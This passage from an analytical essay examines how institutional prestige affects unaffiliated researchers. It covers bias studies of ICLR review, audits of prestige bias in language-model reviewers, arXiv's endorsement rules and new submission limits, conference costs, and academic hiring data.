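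The harm that ICLR described fell mainly on reviewers. One person posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers, and others harassed reviewers or offered them bribes. ICLR froze the discussion, restored all scores to what they were before authors replied to their reviews, and gave every paper a new area chair. Other conferences were less affected. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for conferences on language processing, said in its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) that the effect on its reviewing was very minor because nearly all the reviews were already final.

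ICLR's response affects how to read any study of its 2026 papers. The final scores that year were the reviewers' initial scores, whereas they normally reflect what reviewers thought after hearing from the authors. ICLR asked the new area chairs to work out how the discussion would have ended.

### Borderline papers with equal scores

In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied how area chairs decide when the scores leave the decision open. They started with 31,711 submissions to ICLR from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they found the average score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance and kept the papers within half a standard deviation of it, which left 10,416 borderline papers. The acceptance rate rose from about 12% at the bottom of this band to 86% at the top, so not all of these decisions were close.

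They then compared papers that had at least one author at a top-25 computer science institution with papers that had none, adjusting for score, field, length and year. Data on institutions were available only from 2021 onwards. They split the papers in half and analysed each half separately to see whether a result in one would show up in the other.

| Borderline papers compared | How much lower the acceptance rate was without a top-25 author |
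|---|---|
| Ignoring scores, 2021–2025 | 1.7 points in one half, 3.2 in the other |
| At equal scores, 2021–2025 | 0.5 points in one half, 1.6 in the other |
| At equal scores, with a preprint before the decision | 3.4 points |
| At equal scores, with no such preprint | 0.2 points |
| At equal scores, ICLR 2026 | 2.8 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage arises in the area chair's decision and not in the reviewers' scores, because the difference in scores, about 0.02 standard deviations, was too small to be statistically significant after correction. But the acceptance rate rises by 74 percentage points across a band of scores only one standard deviation wide, so a difference of 0.02 corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points. That is as much as they attribute to area chairs, so the reviewers' scores seem to account for at least half of the total gap.

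Even the gap at equal scores may be due to chance. As a stricter check, Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the prestige labels among each year's papers 9,999 times. In the main sample, 27% of the shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one.

The gap at ICLR 2026 passed the same check, with a probability of 3.3%, and Ibrahim and colleagues call it the strongest single piece of evidence that the effect is real. They fixed their method before collecting the data, which is reassuring, but 2026 was the year of the breach. Two papers with equal first-round scores may have had very different replies to their reviewers, since a large laboratory can run more extra experiments in the time allowed than one person can. A fair area chair would take the replies into account, and this would look like a preference for large laboratories. Some area chairs may also have seen the leaked names.

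The most striking result is the contrast between 3.4 points and 0.2. Whether a paper was also on arXiv should matter a great deal if area chairs were responding to the authors' names, but not if they were responding to something in the paper itself. An area chair may have learned the names without breaking any rule, by seeing the preprint on social media.

There are several reasons to treat this result with caution. Authors choose whether to post, and those at top institutions may post the papers they are most confident in. Ibrahim and colleagues also did not register this comparison in advance. At ICML 2021, Rastogi and colleagues found that the correlation between an institution's rank and acceptance was slightly weaker among papers with a preprint (0.11) than among those without (0.16). One would expect the opposite if preprints were restoring the advantage of prestige, but that comparison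 covered all papers and did not hold scores equal, so it doesn't refute the ICLR result.

Compared with institutions outside the top 25, the top ten had an advantage of only 0.5 points, while those ranked 11th to 25th had an advantage of 1.7. This pattern is also odd, because an area chair impressed by prestige should favour the top ten most.

If the 3.4-point gap is real, it would change the decision on about one borderline paper in 29. Even then, posting a preprint might not hurt the engineer, because the gap could come entirely from a bonus for famous institutions whose names become visible.

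It is also unclear which group in the comparison an unaffiliated researcher belongs to. Ibrahim and colleagues counted any institution outside the top 25 as less prestigious, including company laboratories, so a paper written entirely inside a leading AI company belongs to the "disadvantaged" group. They ignored any author whose affiliation they couldn't identify, and left out a paper only if this was true of all its authors. A solo paper by someone with no employer would therefore be either left out or grouped with papers from some of the best-known employers in the field.

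ICLR has published figures on papers with no author on the reviewing committee, a group that resembles her more closely. These papers, about 15% of which had a single author, made up about 20% of submissions in 2026. The organisers say they desk-rejected a quarter of them and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a reviewer among their authors. These figures are approximate, since a quarter would be nearly 1,000 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections ICLR reported in total. Combined with ICLR's totals, they imply that after desk rejection, very roughly 15% of papers without a reviewer among their authors were accepted, compared with 31% of papers with one.

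That gap of about 16 points is several times larger than any gap Ibrahim and colleagues found at equal scores. Many people in this group do have an institution, such as students and researchers from other fields. Most reviewers did not know who the authors were, so the gap probably reflects mainly what was in the papers.

### Did the disadvantaged papers turn out better?

A lower acceptance rate at equal scores doesn't prove bias, because area chairs also read the paper and the discussion and may notice real strengths that the scores miss. An outcome test, which looks at how papers do later, is meant to settle whether the gap reflects bias, but it can mislead on its own.

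Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, illustrate the problem using the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers from one group repay 71% of the time and borrowers from another 64%, because more of the first group are far above that cutoff. An outcome test would suggest that the bank set a higher standard for the first group, even though it applied the same cutoff to everyone.

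Their solution is to infer a higher bar only when a group is accepted less often *and* its accepted members do better afterwards. To see why this works, suppose the bank uses the same bar for both groups:

- If one group is weaker overall, the borrowers it has above the bar will do no better than the other group's.
- If that group is stronger overall, the bank will lend to it at least as often.

In either case one of the two signs is missing, so both together mean that the bars differ.

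This reasoning works only if the share of applicants who belong to a given group consistently rises or consistently falls from the worst applicants to the best. A group with more people at both extremes does not meet this condition. In a second example from Gaebler and Goel, both signs of discrimination appear even though the bank does not discriminate, again using a single 50% bar. It lends to 38% of the more varied group and 50% of the other, yet the more varied group's borrowers repay more often, 67% of the time against 62%.

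Unaffiliated researchers could well be such a group. ICLR's organisers say that many papers with no reviewer among their authors clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content, but that many "were excellent papers". A two-part test of unaffiliated authors might therefore raise a false alarm.

Ibrahim and colleagues adapted the test to peer review. For accepted papers, they measured citations, two kinds of novelty, and "disruption", which is roughly whether later papers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. They adjusted the citation counts for how widely cited the authors already were.

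Ibrahim and colleagues also followed the rejected ICLR papers, which stay public and often appear elsewhere. A bank can't do the same, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. For the rejected papers, they added a fifth measure, the standing of the journal or conference that eventually published them. If area chairs had demanded more of authors from less prestigious institutions, the rejected papers should include good ones by those authors.

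Review didn't seem to be biased against papers from less prestigious institutions. At equal scores, their accepted papers later did slightly worse on citations, by 0.07 standard deviations, and their rejected papers did worse by 0.10. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 27 such tests across country, gender and institution, and no group had both a lower acceptance rate and better results later.

The country results show why both parts are necessary. Accepted papers from outside Western, rich, democratic countries later got more citations, which would count as a sign of bias in a simple outcome test. But area chairs had accepted papers from those countries at least as often as other papers with the same scores.

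The evidence on rejected papers is weaker because Ibrahim and colleagues could trace only about 70% of them. The rest could include good work that was overlooked. Under the most extreme assumptions about those untraced papers, the difference in citations could range from 0.42 standard deviations worse to 0.30 better.

So the test found no bias, but it would have found none if area chairs were guessing from reputation and guessing accurately. The formula for statistical discrimination given earlier shows why. Take the same numbers, with group averages of 6 and 4, and let the impression be the reviewers' score. To reach the bar of 5.8:

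- a laboratory's paper needs a score of 5.73, because 0.75 × 5.73 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.8
- the engineer's paper needs a score of 6.4, because 0.75 × 6.4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.8

The engineer needs a higher score to get in, and at equal scores she gets in less often. But papers that only just get in are equally good on average, whoever wrote them, so they should do equally well afterwards, and an outcome test should find no difference between them.

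The test can only detect an area chair who marks down unaffiliated authors' papers more than their average quality justifies. If the area chair wrongly believed that these papers averaged 2, the engineer would need a score of 7.07, and a paper of hers with that score would actually be worth 6.3 on average, so her accepted papers would do better than the laboratory's marginal ones.

Even a higher bar for the weaker group could go unnoticed. Ibrahim and colleagues compared papers with equal scores, and the formula predicts that the weaker group's papers will then turn out somewhat worse, which could offset the effect of the higher bar. Any citations that a famous institution attracts regardless of quality would do the same. They tried to correct for both by adjusting for the past record of authors and institutions, and the pattern stayed the same. Their result is good evidence against a large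 and unjustified penalty, but it can't distinguish a neutral area chair from one who uses authors' names to judge quality accurately, which double-blind review is also supposed to prevent.

### The premium from a visible reputation

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studied review scores using more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. They called a paper "open" if it was on arXiv before review began and "blind" if it was not there before decisions came out, and they excluded papers posted in between. Of the papers that received a decision, 5,189 were open and 6,700 were blind.

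They assume that a reviewer who knows the author adds something for reputation, and that a reviewer who doesn't know treats the author as average:

expected score if the author is known = quality + γπ

expected score if the author is hidden = quality + γπ̄

Here π is the author's reputation, from 0 to 1, and π̄ is the average reputation of everyone who submits. The number γ is how many points a reviewer would add for the best possible reputation compared with the worst. "Quality" means the average quality of papers by authors with that reputation, and it is the same in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the premium from being visible:

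premium = γ(π − π̄)

If γ is 0.2 and the average reputation is 0.5, an author with a reputation of 0.9 gains 0.08 points from being known and one with a reputation of 0.1 loses 0.08. Under this formula, revealing names moves points from authors with below-average reputations to those with above-average ones.

To estimate γ, Zhao and colleagues sorted institutions into ten tiers and measured how much the average score rose with each tier. Some of that rise reflects better papers. But if papers from a given tier are equally good whether or not their authors posted them early, any extra rise among those posted early must come from reviewers knowing who wrote them.

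| Whose institution counts | Rise per tier, blind | Rise per tier, open | Difference | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 31% |
| Most reputable author | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 4% |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.8% |

Over the nine steps from the bottom tier to the top, the difference adds up to only 0.06 to 0.19 points. By comparison, ICLR's possible scores in 2026 were two points apart, so if one of four reviewers gives the next score up or down, the paper's average changes by 0.5 points.

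Zhao and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound, because authors who post early already have better reputations and may differ in other ways. But the estimate could also understate the effect of knowing who the authors are, because many reviewers of an "open" paper never look it up. If only a third of reviewers knew, the effect on them would be about three times as large. Zhao and colleagues also cite an earlier study of five years of ICLR, which found that posting early had only a small effect on acceptance, and that the effect was similar for authors of high and low reputation. If visible names changed many decisions, early posting should have helped authors of high reputation more.

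The effect matters most in the middle of the scale. Among open papers, each extra tier raised the chance of averaging at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points, but the chance of averaging at least 7 by only 0.3. More papers score near the middle, so a small increase in scores lifts more of them past a threshold there, even if reviewers are no more easily swayed by a name when a paper is borderline.

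The breach probably did not distort these scores. Zhao and colleagues describe them as post-discussion scores, but ICLR had reset them to the reviewers' initial scores, which were given before the bug existed.

Zhao and colleagues put unranked universities in the bottom tier and gave no tier to hospitals, government bodies, or affiliations they couldn't identify. Someone who had entered "independent researcher" would most likely have no tier and drop out of the main analysis.

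### What AI reviewers do with a name

Some ICLR reviewers now use a language model to write their reviews. For 2026, ICLR ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as written entirely by AI. If reputation biases the reviews that models write, that bias will affect authors even at conferences that don't officially use AI reviewers.

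A model is easier to test than a person because it can review the same paper many times without remembering it. Zhao and colleagues had five recent models review 600 ICLR papers, varying the description of the author. Four models gave scores 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations than as "a less established researcher with limited prior publications". The fifth, gpt-5.6-sol, did not. On average, the anonymous version scored between the two, so anonymity helped the less established author.

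The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report two averages, 0.32 and 0.18, for what appears to be the same set-up. They also treat the simulation as support for their findings about people, but it shows only that models respond to reputation, and human reviewers may not.

Two other studies varied the institution. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers from ICLR 2025, changing only the author's details. They compared eight highly ranked universities with eight lower-ranked ones. The scores were usually the same, but when they differed, every model more often gave the higher score to the paper with the higher-ranked university. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, for example, scored accepted papers higher with the higher-ranked university in 25% of comparisons and lower in 7%.

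A model assigns a probability to each possible score before giving a final one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated the average score weighted by these probabilities, which revealed preferences that the final scores had hidden. Llama 3.1 70B gave both universities the same final score 97% of the time, but its average was higher for the better-ranked university in 57% of comparisons and lower in 28%. Models also tended to favor an author with 100 papers at top venues over an author with none, which would disadvantage anyone submitting a first paper.

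Some of the written reviews mentioned the institution. One Gemini review listed affiliation with the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it suggested limited resources. In a few other cases, a model gave a little-known institution the benefit of the doubt.

*Prestige over merit*, an audit by Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025), found smaller effects. The team had GPT-4o-mini assess ten papers from a leading general science journal under 40 invented names at Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states. Across 402,500 responses, a less prestigious university lowered the quality scores by 1% or less and raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%. The journal had already published all ten papers, so few were close to rejection, and Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on weaker work. GPT-4o-mini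 is also now an old model, as are the nine in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues.

Every invented author in these two audits had a university, so we don't know how a model would treat an author listed as an "independent researcher".

Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations before a model sees a paper, and point out that this is easier to enforce with a model than with a person. But in their own experiment, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers without internet access, because earlier versions or press coverage had been in its training data. The researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts before it stopped. A model is far more likely to recognise a widely discussed paper than the engineer's, so removing names could end up hiding only unknown authors. A model that can search the web could also look up every preprint, which most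 human reviewers don't bother to do.

AI reviewers could also make a small bias harder to escape. Human reviewers differ in whether they care about prestige, so an author who resubmits a paper to another conference may get a reviewer who doesn't. If reviewers at every conference rely on the same few models, the resubmitted paper will often face the same bias again.

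## What must someone without an institution do to post or submit a paper?

Submitting to a conference without an institution mostly takes paperwork and, if the paper is accepted, money. Posting on arXiv is harder, because a newcomer usually needs an established author to vouch for them. arXiv tightened its rules four times between October 2025 and October 2026, as large numbers of AI-written papers arrived. Most of these changes are easier to comply with for people who have colleagues, though arXiv did not aim any of them at unaffiliated researchers.

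### Finding an endorser

arXiv asks for an endorsement when someone first submits to a subject area. Suppose the engineer with the paper on monitoring AI agents opens an account with her personal email address and starts a submission in computer science. arXiv sends her an endorsement code, and she has to find an established author who will enter it on arXiv's website.

To endorse someone, an author must have posted a certain number of papers to arXiv in the same area. Only papers submitted between three months and five years ago count. The number varies by field, and arXiv tries to set it low enough that any scientist active in the field for a few years can endorse. A respected AI safety researcher who writes only for the Alignment Forum can't endorse anyone.

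arXiv advises newcomers to ask someone they know personally, such as a thesis adviser. The engineer has no adviser, so she has to follow arXiv's other suggestion and look up the papers she cites. A link below each abstract shows which of its authors can endorse, and she can write to one of them and attach her draft. arXiv asks people not to email large numbers of endorsers at once, or to keep writing to the same one.

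The endorser should either know the engineer or look at her paper. They only have to check that the paper suits the subject area; they don't have to read it closely or check that it is right. arXiv tells endorsers to refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field or whose work has no connection with current research in it. The second condition keeps out cranks, but it could also keep out a good idea that nobody in the field is working on yet.

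The endorser can approve her, formally decline, or ignore the email. arXiv records a formal refusal as a negative vote and doesn't tell her about it, though she may guess. She needs only one approval, so after a refusal she can ask someone else. If nobody agrees, arXiv advises her to put the paper on her own website or send it to a journal.

How long it takes to find an arXiv endorser depends on how often strangers agree to endorse. If each stranger had a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, a researcher's chance of finding an endorser after *n* emails would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% after five emails, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. The 10% is invented, because arXiv does not appear to have published figures on how many people ask for an endorsement, how many get one or how long they wait. arXiv could presumably count requests, since each has its own code.

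Endorsers have some reason to hesitate, since they gain nothing by agreeing and arXiv can suspend their right to endorse. The engineer might do better to look for a co-author who already has an endorsement, because only the submitter needs one.

### What moderators see

An endorsement only lets an author submit to arXiv. A volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the field checks the paper before arXiv posts it. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says moderators generally let an established author's next paper through unless they notice a problem, and are more careful with newcomers' papers. For most papers, moderators need only glance at the title and abstract, and they often know the authors.

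A glance is an unreliable measure of a paper's quality, so by the formula for statistical discrimination given earlier, reputation should count for a lot here. Nobody seems to have tested this by hiding authors' names from arXiv's moderators, as researchers have done with conference reviewers.

Moderators put a smaller share of papers on hold, for instance because they belong in another category or look like nonsense. arXiv can also decline a paper for lacking originality or significance, and it doesn't give authors feedback. Someone who wants to appeal may first have to get the paper accepted by a conventional journal. arXiv warns people whose work it has declined to expect closer scrutiny next time, so an early rejection can make it harder for a newcomer to post later papers.

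arXiv's standard for accepting papers has not been especially high. Greg Morrisett, a member of its board, told FQxI that "if it looks and smells like a scientific paper, we're likely to accept it". That made acceptance fairly accessible to outsiders, who could learn the expected style even if they knew nobody. But a language model can now produce that style in minutes, so moderators can no longer infer much from it.

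This hurts unknown authors even if no rule changes. In the earlier example, *r* (the reliability of the impression a paper makes) was 0.75, and the engineer's paper was rated half a point below a famous laboratory's paper that made the same impression. If fluent AI-written text cuts *r* to 0.5, the estimate for her paper becomes 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, while the laboratory's paper stays at 6, so the gap doubles even though her paper hasn't changed. If most of the worthless new papers also come from unknown authors, the average for her group drops below 4 and she falls further behind.

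### The flood of papers

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its submission cap. That works out at growth of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. arXiv's *spinout faq* puts its staff at nearly 30.

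The rise was steepest in AI. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, writes that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science, but that is hard to reconcile with arXiv's totals. Monthly submissions across all fields rose by about 19,800 over the period. Unless other fields shrank, computer science could have grown sixfold only if it had made up less than a fifth of submissions in 2024, and it was already arXiv's largest field.

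Some people doubt that the number of papers has exploded. The blogger paulgp compared growth rates across several sources of papers and found that most had sped up only a little. Machine learning, where he had expected the biggest jump, grew by 18% a year both before and after 2024. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. arXiv averaged about 24,000 submissions a month not long before it reached 40,000, so a count that stopped in early 2026 would have missed much of the rise.

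It is also unclear how many of the new papers a language model wrote, since arXiv's figures count all submissions. But there are signs the number is large. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*, a news article, describes a study by Zhenyue Zhao, arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg and others that found nearly 150,000 made-up references in papers posted on preprint servers in 2025. Moderators at engrXiv, a smaller server for engineering papers, declined roughly half of all submissions as plausible-sounding AI text came in, according to the server's *wrap of 2025* (2025).

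### Four new rules in a year

arXiv first restricted two kinds of computer science paper that are easy to write without doing new research. These were review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view. Moderators used to accept them at their discretion. Since *Attention Authors* (2025), which arXiv posted on 31 October 2025, authors have had to get them through peer review at a journal or conference first. HKUST Library quotes arXiv's explanation that generative AI had made such papers "fast and easy to write".

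The rule doesn't affect the engineer, whose paper reports an experiment. It matters more to the many people in AI safety who write about what could go wrong with future systems or how governments should respond. People will read a well-known researcher's argument wherever it is published. Someone unknown used to be able to post one on arXiv, if a moderator agreed, and hope to build a reputation before going through peer review.

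In December 2025, arXiv's mathematics section stopped accepting an institutional email address as sufficient proof that a newcomer was a genuine researcher. arXiv extended the change to all fields on 21 January 2026. Ralph Wijers, who then chaired its editorial council, said the main aim was to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in "some rubbish" (Library Learning Space, 2026).

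In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit text from a language model without checking it. 404 Media reports that arXiv will act only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note in the model's output about filling in the real numbers. Once the ban ends, the author must get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it.

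Sigurðsson later described a milder version of this condition, telling CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv would ask for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases" and would typically drop the requirement after three such papers. According to a report reposted by techyes, a moderator has to document the problem and the section's chair has to confirm it before arXiv imposes a ban, and authors can appeal.

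arXiv still lets authors use AI as long as they disclose it, so a careful author with no institution has little to fear from the ban. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, welcomed it because it mainly targets paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers. But someone working alone has nobody to spot a false reference before she submits, and she bears the whole penalty. If a member of a collaboration of thousands submits an offending paper, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration and won't suspend everyone on the author list.

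arXiv does have grounds for some wariness about strangers. Sigurðsson said that "completely unaffiliated" people had submitted papers naming a large collaboration as an author without telling it. When a university researcher adds someone's name without permission, arXiv can refer the case to the university. With an unaffiliated author it has only its own penalties.

The fourth change, which took effect on 1 October 2026, lets each person submit up to two papers per calendar month and have at most three submissions active at once. Previously, moderators limited only the occasional person who submitted far more than anyone could reasonably write. In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich said that a small share of authors was submitting large numbers of poor papers, which could delay everyone else's by days or weeks. Boboris calls the new limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation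 tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

### Has the cap slowed submissions?

There is no sign so far that arXiv's author cap has reduced submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, or 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. The total might have been higher without the cap, and one month of data is too little to tell.

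The cap is also easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the other authors. The physics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same.

A limit of two papers a month is plenty for the engineer, who has written one in eight months. It would matter more to an unaffiliated researcher who uses AI agents to run many small experiments. Five people in a laboratory can post ten papers a month between them, while someone working alone can post only two. Avasthi notes that rejected papers also count towards the limit. Moderators scrutinise newcomers more, so newcomers are probably more likely to lose a slot this way.

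Avasthi's main complaint is that arXiv has restricted everyone in order to stop a few people, without saying when it will lift the cap. She would prefer arXiv to use AI for more of the checking, and to speed up papers that come with their data, code and a record of how the work was done. That would help an outsider with a solid experiment, because moderators would have more than the outsider's name to judge by. Avasthi thinks such a record would be hard to fake on a large scale. But AI agents can now write convincing code and invent data to match, so a person or a program would have to rerun the analysis, and even that wouldn't prove that the experiment took place.

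### Did the January rule make things harder for outsiders?

The January rule removed most of the advantage of having a university email address, but it gave people without one no new way to post to arXiv. Mathematics is the clearest example. According to *Math Endorsement*, a page on arXiv's website, mathematics authors can still get an endorsement automatically only if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted to arXiv.

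| Newcomer submitting in mathematics | Before December 2025 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| University email, no earlier paper | Usually automatic | Needs an endorser |
| University email, co-author of an arXiv paper | Usually automatic | Can be automatic |
| No institutional email, co-author of an arXiv paper | Probably needed an endorser | Needs an endorser |
| No institutional email, no earlier paper | Needed an endorser | Needs an endorser |

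If two people write a paper together and only one has a university email address, arXiv will automatically endorse only that person. It tells the other to switch to an institutional email address, which someone without an institution can't do.

The last row matters most for people like the engineer. She needed an endorser before the change and still does. The Hacker News commenter mindcrime supported the January rule but found it "very distressing" to think how much harder a first submission would be for independent researchers. However, the formal requirement had not changed for most of them.

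The endorsement requirement may still have become harder to meet. Students who used to qualify to submit with a university email address now need endorsements too, so established authors presumably receive more requests. A student can ask a supervisor, who knows the work and wants the paper to appear. The engineer has to email a stranger, who may also be getting requests from people whose papers a language model wrote. An endorser who reads only the draft may have trouble telling her paper from theirs. But if the rule keeps out enough bad submissions, moderators will have more time for the remaining papers, including hers.

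An independent researcher wrote to arXiv in January 2026 to object to its endorsement requirement, and later published the exchange as an *Open Letter* (2026) on Zenodo, a public repository for research files. The researcher argued that the requirement disproportionately harms disabled people, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. The letter also proposed that arXiv accept newcomers' papers provisionally and have its own reviewers decide whether to post them.

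According to the researcher, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that it kept no list of endorsers beyond the information on its site, then closed the case without discussing the proposal. The exchange ended on 16 January, five days before the new rule took effect in all fields, so the researcher was complaining about a barrier that people without institutions already faced.

The letter's legal argument is that US disability law obliged arXiv to discuss an accommodation, because Cornell University ran arXiv and receives federal money. arXiv has since left Cornell to become an independent non-profit, so this argument may no longer apply. The practical objection applies regardless of the law, because someone who finds it hard to approach strangers, or doesn't know anyone to ask, can fail at this stage with a good paper.

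arXiv's general defence is that endorsement keeps its content relevant at a much lower cost than peer review, and that people who can't get endorsed are free to publish elsewhere. Cost is a serious consideration with 40,000 submissions a month, and provisional acceptance would hand more work to the moderators, who are already struggling. arXiv could limit that work by offering the option only to people who have asked several endorsers and had no reply. But without figures on how many people fail to get endorsed, neither arXiv nor its critics can show whether this would help a handful of people a month or hundreds.

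### Conference profiles and costs

Conferences don't ask newcomers for an endorser, but the engineer does need an OpenReview profile, and without an institutional email address she may wait up to two weeks for it. If she first hears about the conference a week before the deadline, she may miss it, while a professor with a university address could still submit. The wait is mostly a nuisance for anyone who knows about it in advance. OpenReview does not appear to publish how many profiles it rejects.

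Some conferences also require authors to help with reviewing. ACL Rolling Review's *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) requires every author to register as a reviewer or area chair, and the organisers desk-reject the paper if anyone fails to. Reviewers who don't submit their reviews on time can lose access to the reviews of their own papers. These conditions apply to everyone, but a first-time reviewer without an institution may have no colleague to ask what a good review looks like.

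Money becomes a problem mainly after acceptance. arXiv is free, and the large machine learning conferences have generally not charged for submissions, but they expect one author per accepted paper to register. Registration typically costs several hundred dollars, and a flight and a week in a hotel can cost more. Universities and companies usually pay these costs for their staff. A trip costing $2,500 in total would use up 7% of a grant like John Wentworth's $35,000, and might equal a month's expenses for someone living on savings. Conferences often offer some financial help, but an author can't count on it when deciding where to submit.

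Publication fees are less of an obstacle in machine learning than in many other sciences. Two respected journals, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, charge authors nothing. In other fields, journals that make papers free to read often charge the author thousands of dollars, which a university may cover through an agreement with the publisher. An unaffiliated author would have to pay or ask for a waiver. These fees are more likely to affect someone who writes about AI policy or biosecurity than someone who runs experiments on language models.

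### Posting somewhere else

A researcher who can't get endorsed can still post her paper on Zenodo, which provides a permanent record and doesn't require anyone to vouch for her. The open letter was posted this way. But Zenodo hosts files of every kind and quality, so readers can learn very little about a paper from finding it there. Machine learning researchers also don't browse Zenodo for new work as they do arXiv.

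Specialised servers such as engrXiv screen what they post, but they cover other subjects and have become stricter for the same reasons as arXiv. A post on LessWrong will reach people in AI safety, but relatively few academics outside it.

Submitting to ICLR is another way to get a paper online, because the conference publishes even the papers it rejects. The engineer wouldn't need an endorser, and she would have a dated copy to show to an employer, though any bad reviews would stay attached to it. Staying off arXiv would also make it harder for reviewers to find out who she is.

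## How much does hiring depend on where an applicant comes from?

Universities recruit most of their professors from a small number of other universities, and nearly all of those professors have a doctorate. AI safety employers have much lower formal requirements. But they get many applicants and checking them takes time, so they rely on references and on training programmes that are hard to get into.

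### Where professors come from

Aaron Clauset and his colleagues (2015) looked up where more than 16,000 professors of business, computer science and history in the United States and Canada had trained. A quarter of universities had trained between 71% and 86% of them, depending on the field.

*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended this to every field, using records of 295,089 professors at 368 American universities. Of the professors with American doctorates, 80% had trained at 20.4% of universities, and more than one in eight had trained at Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin or Stanford.

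These figures can exaggerate the advantage of graduating from a top university, because the universities that train the most professors also tend to award the most doctorates. If every university awarded the same number, the figures would mean that graduates of the top fifth were 16 times as likely as other graduates to become professors. If the top fifth awarded 60% of all doctorates, a number I made up for illustration, its graduates would be only 2.7 times as likely. Wapman and colleagues showed that the number of professors a university employs doesn't explain the inequality, but they didn't adjust for the number of doctorates it awards.

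Few professors work at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them. In mathematics and computing, 13% do. This is partly because Wapman and colleagues count a department as prestigious if other prestigious departments hire its graduates. To allow for that, they made 1,000 random reshuffles of who hired whom, keeping the number of people each university hired and placed the same. The real hierarchy was significantly steeper than the reshuffled ones in 94 of 107 fields.

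The records include only people who got jobs. Without knowing who else applied or how good those applicants were, we still can't conclude that hiring committees are biased.

For someone with no doctorate, the more important figure is that 92.7% of professors have one. Most of the exceptions are in the arts, including theatre, where 67% of professors lack a doctorate. The engineer who wrote the paper on monitoring AI agents would have very little chance of a tenure-track job, however good her paper is.

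We can't tell from Wapman and colleagues' data whether people with doctorates hurt their chances of becoming professors by spending time without an institution. The data cover where professors trained but not what they did next, so a Stanford graduate who worked alone for two years before becoming a professor is counted only as a Stanford graduate.

### Does a prestigious job follow good work or produce it?

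Professors at prestigious universities publish more. The usual explanation is that those universities pick the most productive people, but a good department might also make its members more productive.

Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, tried to separate the two explanations using the careers of 2,453 computer science professors. They matched pairs of professors similar in age, gender, subfield and other respects, then compared their first five years in the job.

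| What the two professors shared | How they differed | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarly prestigious employers | One trained somewhere more prestigious | No detectable difference | 301 more for that person |
| Similarly prestigious training and similar earlier output | One worked somewhere more prestigious | 5.1 more for that person | 344 more for that person |

The prestige of people's employers predicted how much they published, but the prestige of their doctorates did not. Even so, the person with the more prestigious job published more in only 57% of pairs.

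Way and colleagues then looked for signs that prestigious departments simply choose better people. Those who got a job ten places higher in the ranking had published only 0.28 more papers over the previous five years, which is far too few to explain the later gap. Prestigious departments did not get rid of more people either, and new professors did not generally drift towards their department's usual output. By elimination, Way and colleagues concluded that the departments themselves help people to publish. Professors in larger departments, and in those with more doctoral students per professor, published more. (In computer science, professors usually put their names on their students' papers, so some of the extra output is the students' work.)

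A committee may see promise that isn't reflected in publication counts, for instance in a recommendation letter. Way and colleagues reply that such promise should already have shown up in earlier publications, which is reasonable but not conclusive. Equal output after hiring also doesn't prove that training makes no difference, because someone hired from an obscure university was probably exceptional in some way.

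The engineer lacks the doctoral students and department that seem to raise output. An employer who compares her one paper in eight months with a laboratory researcher's four is partly comparing their surroundings. It's unclear how much to allow for this, because everyone in the study had a faculty job.

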